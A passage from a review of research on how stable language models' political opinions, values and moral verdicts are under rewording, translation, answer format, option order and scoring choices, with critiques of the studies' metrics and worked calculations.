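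Haller and colleagues had enough versions to also look at whether particular features of the wording pushed answers one way. Models agreed more with statements that expressed positive sentiment. If this carries over to other questions, a campaign's cheerful description of a policy will get more support from a model than a neutral one.

### The case that large models are consistent

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, published the same year, reached a more favourable conclusion. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, large models were fairly consistent between paraphrases across 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, and at least as consistent as the study's 165 human participants.

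The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. This study's main results concern models with at least 34 billion parameters, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, while the Political Compass study rephrased its instructions for GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter model. Ceron and colleagues tested small and large models, and their results fit both conclusions. Across paraphrases, their 7-billion-parameter models had kappas of 0.52 and 0.60, compared with 0.89 for Llama 2 70B.

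The topics also differ. The 8,000 questions include uncontroversial ones, on subjects such as Thanksgiving, and models answered these more consistently than questions about euthanasia. The Political Compass Test has few uncontroversial statements because it is meant to separate people by their political views.

The choice of metric may matter most. The study compared the probabilities that a model gave to the possible answers, rather than counting contradictions. For each question, it found a central set of probabilities and averaged how far the probabilities under each wording were from it. The result is 0 if the probabilities are the same under every wording, and about 0.46 if a model switches completely between yes and no. A change from 51 to 49 percent barely affects this measure, although it reverses the answer printed at temperature 0.

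This makes the comparison with people less fair than it looks. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 under all five wordings of a question gets a perfect score. A person who is equally torn, and says yes to three wordings and no to two, gets a poor score, because the researchers could see only the person's answers and had to treat each as certain. If they had sampled one answer per wording from the model, its answers would have looked much like the person's.

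The metric may also explain an odd result about base models, which developers have not trained to act as assistants. This study found them more consistent than the finished versions, but Ceron and colleagues could not get reliable answers from base models. A model that assigns nearly even odds to the possible answers would produce both results, because its probabilities would hardly change with the wording and its sampled answers would be nearly random.

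The two positions are compatible because a large model's probabilities usually move little when a question is paraphrased, but a small movement can change the answer on questions where the model is close to evenly split. The paraphrase score doesn't include negated questions, on which even Llama 2 70B did badly.

### Yes-or-no opinions in 2026

Alhetelah and Ahmad tested five models on their 200 questions at temperature 0 and allowed only the answers "yes", "no" and "neither". They measured the share of each model's answers that matched its most common answer to the same question. DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all scored about 90 percent.

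This measure gives higher figures than a comparison of pairs would. If one of five paraphrases gets a different answer, 80 percent of the answers match the majority, but only six of the ten possible pairs agree. A model could score 90 percent by giving the same answer to all five paraphrases of half the questions and one differing answer on each of the others, but only 80 percent of its pairs would agree.

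Kappa between the original questions and their paraphrases separated the models more clearly. It was between 0.64 and 0.67 for the three leaders and about 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, though those two also had high raw consistency. Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that these two models are more sensitive to wording. But the models may instead have given the same answer to nearly every question, which lowers kappa even if rewording changes little. The two agreed with each other on 93 percent of prompts, as they would if both mostly said yes, but the paper doesn't report how often each answer occurred.

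The answers depended far more on the model than on the paraphrase. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually matched its own majority answer, but it agreed with each of the other models on only 33 to 48 percent of prompts.

### Votes on parliamentary motions

Chen and colleagues had models vote on thousands of motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments instead of answering questionnaires, then compared the models' votes with those of the parties. For the Dutch and Norwegian motions, they also varied the prompt by adding detail, reversing the order of the options, or replacing "for" and "against" with pairs such as "support" and "oppose".

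Small models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B changed a noticeable share of their votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely changed any. Choosing between one of the label pairs, "favorable" and "detrimental", arguably requires a different judgement from voting, since a legislator may vote against a harmless motion because it is a waste of money. But even the models that changed many votes still voted most like left-wing and centre-left parties and least like right-wing conservative ones.

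A simple calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model votes with one party 75 percent of the time and with another 40 percent of the time, and that a new prompt reverses a random tenth of its votes. Its expected agreement with the first party falls to 70 percent, and with the second it rises to 42 percent. Random reversals pull both figures towards 50 percent without changing their order. If a prompt made the model vote for everything, the changes would all go in one direction and wouldn't cancel out. The stable pattern suggests that the changes Chen and colleagues saw were mostly the kind that cancel out, but it doesn't show how Mistral 7B would vote on a particular motion.

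### Three hundred versions of the test

Debevc and colleagues returned to the Political Compass Test with a much larger design. They tested eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. They also varied the instruction, the text before it, the order of the prompt's parts, the answer labels and, where they assigned the model a political character, its description. Running every combination would have taken far too much computation, so they drew 300 for each set-up, using a method that used each language and each instruction about equally often.

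Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, one of the largest effects. Changing the instruction, the labels or the order of the options also meaningfully affected the scores of every model except the smallest. The researchers conclude that a score from a single run of the test reflects both the model's tendencies and arbitrary features of the prompt.

Ten values drawn from a normal distribution span about three standard deviations on average. With a standard deviation of 0.7 points, ten versions would typically spread over about two points on each axis, which is closer to the three-unit gap for GPT-3.5 than the standard deviation alone suggests.

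Temperature also changes how much rewording appears to affect a model's answers. Debevc and colleagues read each answer's probability directly, then calculated how much answers would vary at different temperatures. For the larger models, total variability stayed about the same, but at lower temperatures more of it came from differences between prompts and less from differences between reruns. Running a model at temperature 0 therefore makes its answers look steadier on a retest but increases the effect of rewording. Most of the studies that counted contradictions used temperature 0.

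The average over 300 prompts is a better estimate than any single pass, but it doesn't show how consistent a model's answers are. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, was near the centre of the map. Its answers to individual statements leaned left or libertarian half the time, as random answers would, so it had no detectable political leaning. About 70 percent of Gemma 3 27B's answers leaned left or libertarian, so its position on the map reflects a real tendency, though the rest of its answers leaned the other way.

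### Translation as rewording

Translating a question changes all of its words, and a translator can't always keep the meaning. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* tried to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the translator's choices. It gave five models the Political Compass Test in English, Spanish and French, first in the official versions, then in new machine translations of the English, then in paraphrases of all three.

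With the official versions, GPT-3.5 moved from (−5.7, −3.9) in English to (−0.9, 0.3) in French. The other models moved less and often in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2 was 1.7 points further left on the economic axis in French than in English.

Bad translation explains little of the differences between languages. Ten statements changed meaning between the official English and Spanish versions, but leaving them out did not reverse any of the clear differences between those two languages. Twelve of the thirteen clearest differences between languages persisted with the new machine translations.

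Paraphrasing was more disruptive. The table shows how much further right each model scored on the economic axis in Spanish than in English. A negative number means the model scored further left in Spanish.

| Model | Official versions | New Spanish translation | Both versions paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 |
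| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

An auditor using the official questionnaire would report that GPT-3.5 is further right in Spanish and that three of the other four models hardly differ between languages. Using the paraphrases, the same auditor would report that GPT-3.5 doesn't differ and that the other four are further left in Spanish. Yet answers to the two wordings correlated at over 0.9.

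The change probably comes largely from the models' English answers. Paraphrasing the English statements moved four of the five models 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right, which shifted every comparison with English. Because the two sets of answers were collected at different times, some of this shift may come from changes in the models rather than the wording.

The same paper, however, cites work by Weeber and colleagues that found very few differences in models' answers across five Western European languages. That study kept only the six of fifteen models that passed its robustness tests, so its result may hold mainly for models that are already robust.

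### Which answers change

In these studies, answers changed more on some statements and topics than on others. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* found most of the contradictions in a subset of the statements, and GPT-3.5 never contradicted itself on 39 of the 62. In the comparison of official English and Spanish versions, five statements accounted for 57 percent of the movement on the economic axis. When *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* asked related questions about a single topic, models gave inconsistent answers on euthanasia and religious freedom but not on women's rights or income inequality, and its human participants showed a similar pattern.

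An average over statements is therefore steadier than the individual answers, though how steady depends on the conclusion drawn from it. In most of these studies, larger models still leaned left and libertarian after rewording, but finer comparisons often changed. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the ranking within four or five of the ten pairs of models, although some of those models were nearly tied.

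A high average consistency score over 200 questions is weak evidence that a model holds a particular view, such as support for euthanasia, because that question may well be among the few on which its answer changes. A researcher who wants to make that claim needs to test many wordings of the question, including negated ones.

Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, made models' answers more stable by putting real people's survey answers into the prompt as examples. As with simulated respondents, some of the added stability may come from the model imitating the text of the prompt, and a researcher would have to change the examples to find out how much.

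The newest model in these studies is GPT-5.2, and many of the most striking results come from GPT-3.5 and models with 7 billion parameters. Larger models were generally steadier across paraphrases, so current models may well do better than those did. GPT-5.2's answers to the official and paraphrased English statements correlated at 0.95, but its economic score still differed by almost a full point between Spanish and English.

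## Changing the answer format

Every prompt that asks for an opinion also sets the form of the answer: yes or no, a letter from a list, a number on a scale, or a paragraph. A researcher can reword a question 500 times without changing this form, so if the form biases answers in one direction, all 500 wordings will share that bias.

### Why averaging over paraphrases doesn't help

Suppose a model's view would lead it to pick a certain option with probability *p*. On a share *g* of occasions, however, it ignores the question and picks whatever the prompt labels "A". The chance that it picks the option is then

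(1 − *g*)*p* + *g* if the option is "A"

(1 − *g*)*p* if it is "B"

With *p* = 0.6 and *g* = 0.3, the model picks the option 72 percent of the time when it is "A" and 42 percent of the time when it is "B". Answers to paraphrases of the question vary around one of these figures, so averaging over more paraphrases gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Statisticians call this error bias because, unlike random error, it doesn't shrink with repetition. It even raises reliability, as the length bias does in Kishore's simulation.

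Swapping the two options reveals the problem. The gap between 72 and 42 percent is *g*, and their average is 57 percent, slightly closer to 50 than the original 60. Dividing 0.42 by 1 − *g* recovers the original 0.6, provided the model ignores the question equally often in both orders.

Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, tested whether averaging over prompts removes this bias. They asked open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters 206 questions from the World Values Survey and averaged each model's answers over three prompt styles. When they reversed the labels or replaced the letters with numbers, the answers still changed considerably, though less in the larger models.

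The effect on a published score can be large. Debevc and colleagues calculated the Political Compass result of a respondent who always picks the first option, which is "strongly disagree" in the standard order. The economic score is 0.0 and the social score is +4.36, well into the authoritarian half of the map. Far more statements count towards the social score than the economic score, so a fixed answer moves it further from zero.

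### Option order and labels

The best-known early evidence comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to collect facts about people's households, work and health. For each question they tried many orders of the options, recorded the probability the model gave to each letter, and calculated

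A-bias = average probability of "A" − 1 / number of options

A-bias is a model's tendency to choose the option labeled "A", and it is zero for a model that responds only to the content of the options. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Reversing the order of "male" and "female" could make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many women or far too few.

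Once the researchers averaged over the orders of the answer choices, the answers of base models were nearly uniform, as if chosen at random. This could explain earlier claims that models represent some social groups better than others, because a model that answers at random will look most like whichever group has the most evenly spread answers. Questions about sex, income or recent childbirth are an odd test, since a model has no such facts to report, but the same explanation also worked for other surveys used in earlier studies.

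Those models are now old, and newer ones do not all lean towards "A". In 2026, Huang measured how much position and wording biased the answers of frontier models in 23 set-ups. Both Google set-ups leaned towards the option printed first, while all the sizeable position effects in Claude models favoured the last. The same model could lean the opposite way when the labels changed. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning showed little bias of any kind, but Huang concludes that progress at the frontier is not removing these biases.

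The answers of small open models can still shift a great deal. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for a model with 3.5 billion parameters, and the model's average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found order effects on opinion questions in all three models it tested, which had 7 to 12 billion parameters. With some orders, two of the models gave much the same response to every question.

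An average can hide these changes. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) moved the "unknown" option between three positions in questions about social groups. Using one fixed order misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, but on 7.8 percent of the questions the model switched between "unknown" and a definite answer when only the option's position changed.

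According to a review of the evidence by Didenko and colleagues, the order of the options still biases a model's answers when the model is told that the order is random or reasons before it answers. A researcher who can see only the model's text therefore has to vary the order. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put every option in every position once.

Balancing the order also makes a model that ignores the questions look neutral. Gemma 3 1B, for example, ended up near the centre of the Political Compass. A 50–50 result can therefore mean that a model is indifferent or that it didn't process the question, and researchers need another test to tell which.

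### Biases known from human surveys

Since survey researchers already know how format affects people, it would be convenient if models reacted in the same way. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested this on nine models from the GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 generation. They wrote 2,578 pairs of questions and collected 50 answers to each version. Some pairs contained one of five changes that shift human answers:

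- turning a choice into a statement to agree with
- replacing "allow" with "forbid"
- reversing the options
- adding "don't know"
- removing the middle of a scale

Other pairs differed only in typing errors, which people mostly read past.

No model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's on all five survey changes, and every model's answers shifted significantly in response to typos. Chat models, which developers train further on human ratings, were less sensitive to the survey changes than base models but more sensitive to typos. Where both versions of a model reacted to typos, the chat version's reaction was 81 percent larger on average. People are most easily swayed when they are unsure of their opinion, but models rarely shifted on questions where their answers were uncertain.

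This result also comes from old models. The list of human biases is still useful for choosing which changes to test, but it doesn't predict which way a model's answers will shift.

### Leaning towards yes or no

Acquiescence is the human bias that matters most for studies of belief, because so many of them ask whether a model agrees with a statement. Tjuatja and colleagues tested it with only 176 pairs, and their "wouldn't you agree" questions were ambiguous. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test, with five models and 37,975 question variations in English, German and Polish. The questions were about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid. Each appeared as a neutral choice ("Valid" or "Void") and in several yes-or-no forms, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

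Braun concluded that in English the models lean towards "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. This is the opposite of the human tendency, which favours "yes" by around 10 percent. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

The published counts only partly support this conclusion. A "no" to the "disagree" question means the clause is valid, so it corresponds to the first option of the neutral question. Braun instead compared the number of "no" answers with how often the models chose the second option, which means the opposite. The table sorts the English answers by meaning and shows how often each model rejected the statement.

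| Model | Neutral choice | "Do you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 33% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 62% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 58% | 57% |

Every model rejected the statement more often in both the "agree" and "disagree" forms than in the neutral one. A general pull towards "no" would instead have produced more rejections under "agree" and fewer under "disagree". Four of the five models rejected the statement most often when that required answering "yes", as we would expect from acquiescence, and GPT-4o showed almost no difference. The neutral form is an imperfect baseline, because the accepting answer always came first and a pull towards the first option would have lowered the number of rejections.

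The format clearly changed the answers, but these data don't establish the direction of the change. Legal questions with correct answers may also be a poor guide to how models answer opinion questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that current models, including ones that reason before answering, can still lean strongly towards "yes" or "no". Which one depends on the model, so researchers can't correct for acquiescence with one standard adjustment.

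### Reversed scales and numbered answers

Researchers often use a model's survey answers as evidence that it shares the values of a particular culture. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much such results depend on the answer format. They gave 180 questions from international opinion surveys to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Each question had a four-point scale and human answers from 15 countries. They ran each prompt three times at temperature 0 and averaged the runs.

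Two changes to the answer format kept the meaning the same. One reversed the scale, so that 1 stood for "not at all important" instead of "very important". The other had models reply with the full text of an option instead of its number. All five models changed their answers significantly.

To judge the size of these shifts, Khan and colleagues converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1, on which the standard deviation between the 15 countries was 0.114. The shifts caused by format were often larger. A study that used only one format could therefore report that a model resembles one country more than another when the resemblance is a result of how the scale was numbered.

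The difference between national averages, 0.114, is a small one to compare against. One step on a four-point scale is 0.333, so 0.114 is about a third of a step. National averages differ little because they hide most of the disagreement among individuals. The comparison is fair for claims about which culture a model resembles, since those claims rest on the same small differences. But a shift of that size doesn't show that a model's answers are random, or that it would switch from strong support to strong opposition.

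### The hiring experiment

Khan and colleagues also looked for values that models express through decisions. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of a set of cover letters for technology jobs in two contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. This produced 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions from the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. The five models then rated the letters as if assessing applicants.

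The researchers changed the task in four ways and checked whether the average ratings shifted significantly (*p* < 0.05).

| Change to the task | Dimensions affected, out of six |
|---|---|
| Comparing two letters, or rating each separately | 3 |
| A scale with four, five or six points | 5 |
| Acting as hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 3 |
| Giving reasons before the rating, or only the rating | 3 |

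That makes 14 significant shifts in 24 tests, when chance alone would produce about one. Every dimension shifted under at least one change.

Some of these changes affect more than the format. An applicant might reasonably like a letter that a hiring manager would not, and a model that writes out its reasons does more reasoning before it decides. The effect of the number of points on the scale is harder to justify, because that number has nothing to do with the letters. But part of this effect may come from the midpoint of a five-point scale, which lets the model stay neutral in a way that four-point and six-point scales don't.

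### Forced choices and indifference

Whether a model may stay neutral is central to the dispute over a prominent claim about AI values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued that large models have coherent value systems. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and an asteroid striking the Earth, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. The models had to answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order at temperature 1.

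They then looked for a set of utilities, meaning numbers for how much a model values each outcome, that would reproduce its choices. In their model each utility varies from one occasion to the next around a mean *μ* with variance *σ*², and

probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. If two outcomes have the same mean, the model picks each half the time, and the further apart the means are, the more one-sided its choices become.

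The fit improved with model size. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, fell below 1 percent in the largest models. Random choices would produce them 25 percent of the time, since two of the eight ways to settle three pairs are circular. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated highly across seven languages, different phrasings, typing errors, and labels such as "1" and "2" in place of "A" and "B".

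This is evidence that models' preferences aren't just noise. But the outcomes differ enormously in desirability, and a model that consistently ranks an asteroid strike below a kayak may not have a stable preference between two similar outcomes. All the robustness checks also used forced choices, so they don't show what happens when a model can decline.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison of countries with two answer formats. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as in the original study. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" for every pair, so all eleven countries received the same score.

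*Utility Engineering* partly answers this objection. In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model forced to choose can express indifference by always picking the same letter. GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever option was listed first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. They average over both orders, so always picking "A" counts as a 50–50 preference. This averaging made the utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

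If GPT-4o were completely indifferent between countries, this method should therefore have produced an exchange rate of one life for one life. The forced choices must contain some tilt. How strong it is remains unclear, because an exchange rate can turn a slight tilt into a shocking number. Mazeika and colleagues fit the utility of saving *N* lives in a country as

utility = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

If *a* is the same for two countries, setting their utilities equal gives

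*N*₁ / *N*₂ = *e*^((*b*₂ − *b*₁) / *a*)

The exchange rate depends on the gap in utility between the countries relative to *a*, which measures how much utility rises with the number of lives. A rate of ten to one means that changing the country affects utility as much as multiplying the lives by ten. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each of these changes shifts utility by only 0.2. With a variance of 1 for each utility, the model would choose the preferred country in just 56 percent of choices between equal numbers of lives. GPT-4o could therefore have an exchange rate of ten to one and still sensibly answer "no preference".

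"No preference" may be a trained response. Mazeika and colleagues expected that a model might deny valuing some nationalities more if asked outright, and regarded its many choices as better evidence. People can also sincerely endorse equality and still discriminate. So Khan and colleagues' result undermines the claim that GPT-4o holds a strong ranking of nationalities, but it doesn't rule out a weak bias that could matter if a system had to allocate scarce aid and couldn't decline to choose.

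### Neutral answers and the match with choices

Researchers often check a model's stated values against its choices in concrete situations. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) shows that the result depends heavily on where neutral answers are allowed. In the study, 24 models compared 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in the abstract, then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set these values against each other. Each task gave one ranking of the values, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the two.

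When models had to pick a side on both the abstract values and the dilemmas, the correlation between their two sets of answers varied widely from model to model. It rose markedly when they could answer "equal preference" or "depends" about the abstract values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, it went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

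The increase occurred because the rankings left out neutral answers, which made up 48 to 100 percent of the answers to the abstract comparisons, depending on the model. In the remaining comparisons, the model chose a side even though it could have answered neutrally, so these contained less noise from arbitrary choices.

The collapse is harder to interpret. Some models were neutral in nearly all the dilemmas, which left few choices from which to build a ranking, and an unreliable ranking can't correlate strongly with anything. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 and the stated ranking has a reliability of 0.9. If the reliability of the ranking from the dilemmas fell from 0.8 to 0.1, the observed correlation would fall from 0.68 to 0.24, even if the model's values didn't change. Noise alone wouldn't make the correlation negative on average, but with only 16 values, some negative results will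 occur by chance. The few dilemmas in which a model makes a choice may also be unusual.

Neutral answers, like refusals, therefore need to be reported separately. If a model answers "depends" in 95 percent of dilemmas, that is itself a finding about its values, and a correlation based on the other 5 percent is weak evidence of how it would usually behave.

### Answers in the model's own words

A free-text question removes the list of options. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences, many of them political, such as "Abortion access in America should be". The base model often continued in a partisan voice, sometimes left-wing and sometimes right-wing. The version trained as an assistant instead described the issue as complex or listed arguments on several sides.

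Tam argues that the left-wing lean in many earlier studies may come from the format. A test like the Political Compass has no way to record "there are arguments on both sides", so the model has to pick a side, and its default choices may happen to be ones scored as left-wing.

This hypothesis is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The experiment tested only one small model, and unfinished sentences differ from questionnaire statements in more than answer format. A cleaner test would put the same statements to the same model in both formats. Even if the hypothesis is right, a tendency to choose left-wing answers under pressure would still affect users who insist on a one-word reply.

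Models don't always give neutral answers when they can respond in their own words. In Huang's moral dilemmas, they nearly always committed to one course of action. Part of the difference from political questions may be that developers train assistants to be even-handed about party politics in particular.

Researchers also have to sort open answers into categories before counting them, and some answers don't fit. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, 123 of Gemma 12B's 3,160 replies didn't suit the question or its original options. Letting the model reason first reduced the number to 69.

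### Instability that comes from scoring

If a scoring program misreads a model's replies, the answers can appear to change when they haven't. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such errors cause much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six sets of questions with correct answers, using twelve versions of the instructions. They first scored the replies with conventional methods, which compare the probabilities of the option letters or search the text for an expected pattern. They then used a second language model to judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

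On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the twelve versions under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between rankings of the same four models under different instructions from 0.30 to 0.92. For mathematics problems, where the conventional program could recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results, so a carefully written program can work as well as a judge.

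*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) supports this argument. It scored calculations by running the code that models wrote, and paraphrasing had no effect on accuracy that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Telling models to write only code did lower small models' scores, because more of their replies contained no runnable code.

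However, individual answers can change even when average scores are stable. Hua and colleagues also had people check the replies to 50 questions from each set. Of the hardest science questions they checked, only 52 percent were answered correctly under all twelve versions or incorrectly under all twelve. For the other 48 percent, changing the instructions changed whether the answer was correct, even when people did the scoring.

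The wording of the options affects scores too. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) replaced the correct option in a multiple-choice test with whichever paraphrase scored highest, and accuracy rose by about 8 to 14 percent. Picking the best paraphrase guarantees some increase, but the result suggests that a model can choose an option because its phrasing is familiar rather than because of its meaning. Opinion surveys have the same weakness, but it is harder to detect because they have no correct answers.

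Sometimes a program reads a reply correctly but puts it in the wrong category. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied whether models abandon an answer when a user pushes back. They appeared to do so 0.9 percent of the time with one wording of the pushback and 25 to 30 percent with three paraphrases. The paraphrases left out the original wording's request to reconsider. One paraphrase said that the model's friends disagreed. Models replied that they had no friends, and the grading counted this as giving up the answer.

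Scoring errors can't explain all the instability in studies of values. In Braun's study, over 99 percent of the replies to yes-or-no questions were only "yes" or "no", so there was little to misread. Shen and colleagues compared three ways of scoring the same survey questions: the probability of the option's letter, the probability of the whole option, and the text the model wrote. Scoring whole options gave the steadiest results, but answers still varied considerably under all three methods. Shen and colleagues also found that a careless scoring choice can create apparent instability. Some models put most of their probability on the letter "A" with a space in front of it, which is a different token from "A" alone. Reading one token instead of the other could change more than half of a model's answers.

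## Moral verdicts and stated preferences

Most studies of rewording test one kind of change, and they use different models and questions, so their results are hard to compare. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured several kinds of change on the same set of everyday moral dilemmas.

### One set of dilemmas, six kinds of change

Four models judged the dilemmas in 2,939 posts from early 2025 on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. In one post, the narrator nudges his girlfriend away from caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious, and she feels judged. For each post, each model chose one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other person is at fault, everyone is, no one is, or the post leaves out too much to tell.

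Each model judged the original posts three times at temperature 0.4, and its most common verdict became the reference. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote every post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, such as deleting a minor sentence or adding a remark about the weather. Six added a persuasive cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two retold the whole story. On a smaller sample, van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the instructions. Except in the top row, the table shows the percentage of verdicts that differed from the reference.

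| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen 2.5 72B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("noise floor") | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| Surface edits | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Persuasive cues | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Story retold | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| Explanation before verdict | 21 | 13 | 27 | 30 | 22.8 |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 39 | 11 | 19 | 21 | 22.5 |
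| Free-form advice | 47 | 53 | 51 | 69 | 55.0 |

### Reading the noise floor

At 7.5 percent, surface edits seem to add nothing to the 8.3 percent that comes from rerunning the prompt, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva read the table this way. But their noise floor is the share of dilemmas on which three runs were not unanimous, and three runs have more chances to disagree than two. If a model gives one verdict with probability *p* and another with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, then

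chance that three runs are not unanimous = 3*pq*

chance that a new run departs from the majority of three = *pq* + 4*p*²*q*²

The other rows should be compared with the second quantity, which always lies between *pq* and 2*pq*. This correction reduces a noise floor of 8.3 percent to between 2.8 and 5.5 percent, so surface edits add roughly two to five points. For GPT-4.1, the corrected floor is at most 2.6 percent, well below its surface flip rate of 7.3 percent. Only DeepSeek has a surface flip rate within its corrected floor. The effect of surface edits is small but probably not zero.

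Some of it may come from flawed edits. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict, but one flagged unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also found that plain paraphrases have little effect. It reworded 262 dilemmas about what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. Four models showed no statistically reliable change in how often they put the living thing first, though individual answers may have flipped in both directions and cancelled out in the average.

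When Huang reran identical yes-or-no prompts days or weeks later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8 percent of the time, and a model called Luna 85.6 percent. Luna's average stance across all the dilemmas still moved by only 0.001.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) has a better baseline for random variation, because it measures that variation the same way it measures the effect of rewording. It gave models high-stakes decisions with the odds described either as gains or as losses. In conversational prompts, pairs of answers to the same description disagreed 7.1 percent of the time, and pairs of answers to different descriptions disagreed 34.3 percent of the time. The facts and numbers were the same in both descriptions, so it is hard to defend the extra 27 percentage points as a response to a different question.

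### Is a retold story the same question?

Retelling the story changed 24.3 percent of verdicts, far above every estimate of the noise floor. In 37.9 percent of dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after the surface edits but changed when the story was retold. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute these changes to the narrator's perspective, but the results of their two retellings suggest perspective explains only part of the effect.

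When one retelling replaced "I" with "the main person", 27.3 percent of verdicts flipped. The other kept the first person but removed the Reddit slang and ended with "Am I at fault?" instead of "Am I the asshole?", and 21.3 percent flipped. So most of the effect appeared even when the story stayed in the first person.

The answer labels changed along with the story. According to the prompts printed in the paper, models judged the originals with the forum's own labels, such as "You're the Asshole", and the retellings with labels such as "At fault". These labels differ in meaning, since someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault but may not be an asshole. To isolate the effect of the narrator, a researcher would have to compare the first-person and third-person retellings, using the same labels for both.

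Even that comparison might not hold the question constant. A sensible judge might discount a first-person account because the narrator has an interest in the verdict, but accept a neutral third-person account because it reads like established fact. The two versions are therefore not quite the same question by the test used earlier for political paraphrases, since an informed person with a settled view could answer them differently.

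The persuasive cues suggest that models treat a narrator's manner as evidence. When the narrator of the tea story wrote "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. Across all the dilemmas, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points, and a report that other people blamed the narrator raised it by 4.3 points. These cues add information, so the changes in verdict they cause aren't simply measurement error.

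Models are not always this cautious about narrators. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) presented conflicts from each side in turn, and its base model sided with whoever was telling the story in 45.3 percent of cases, whereas caution about biased narrators would lead a model to side with the other party.

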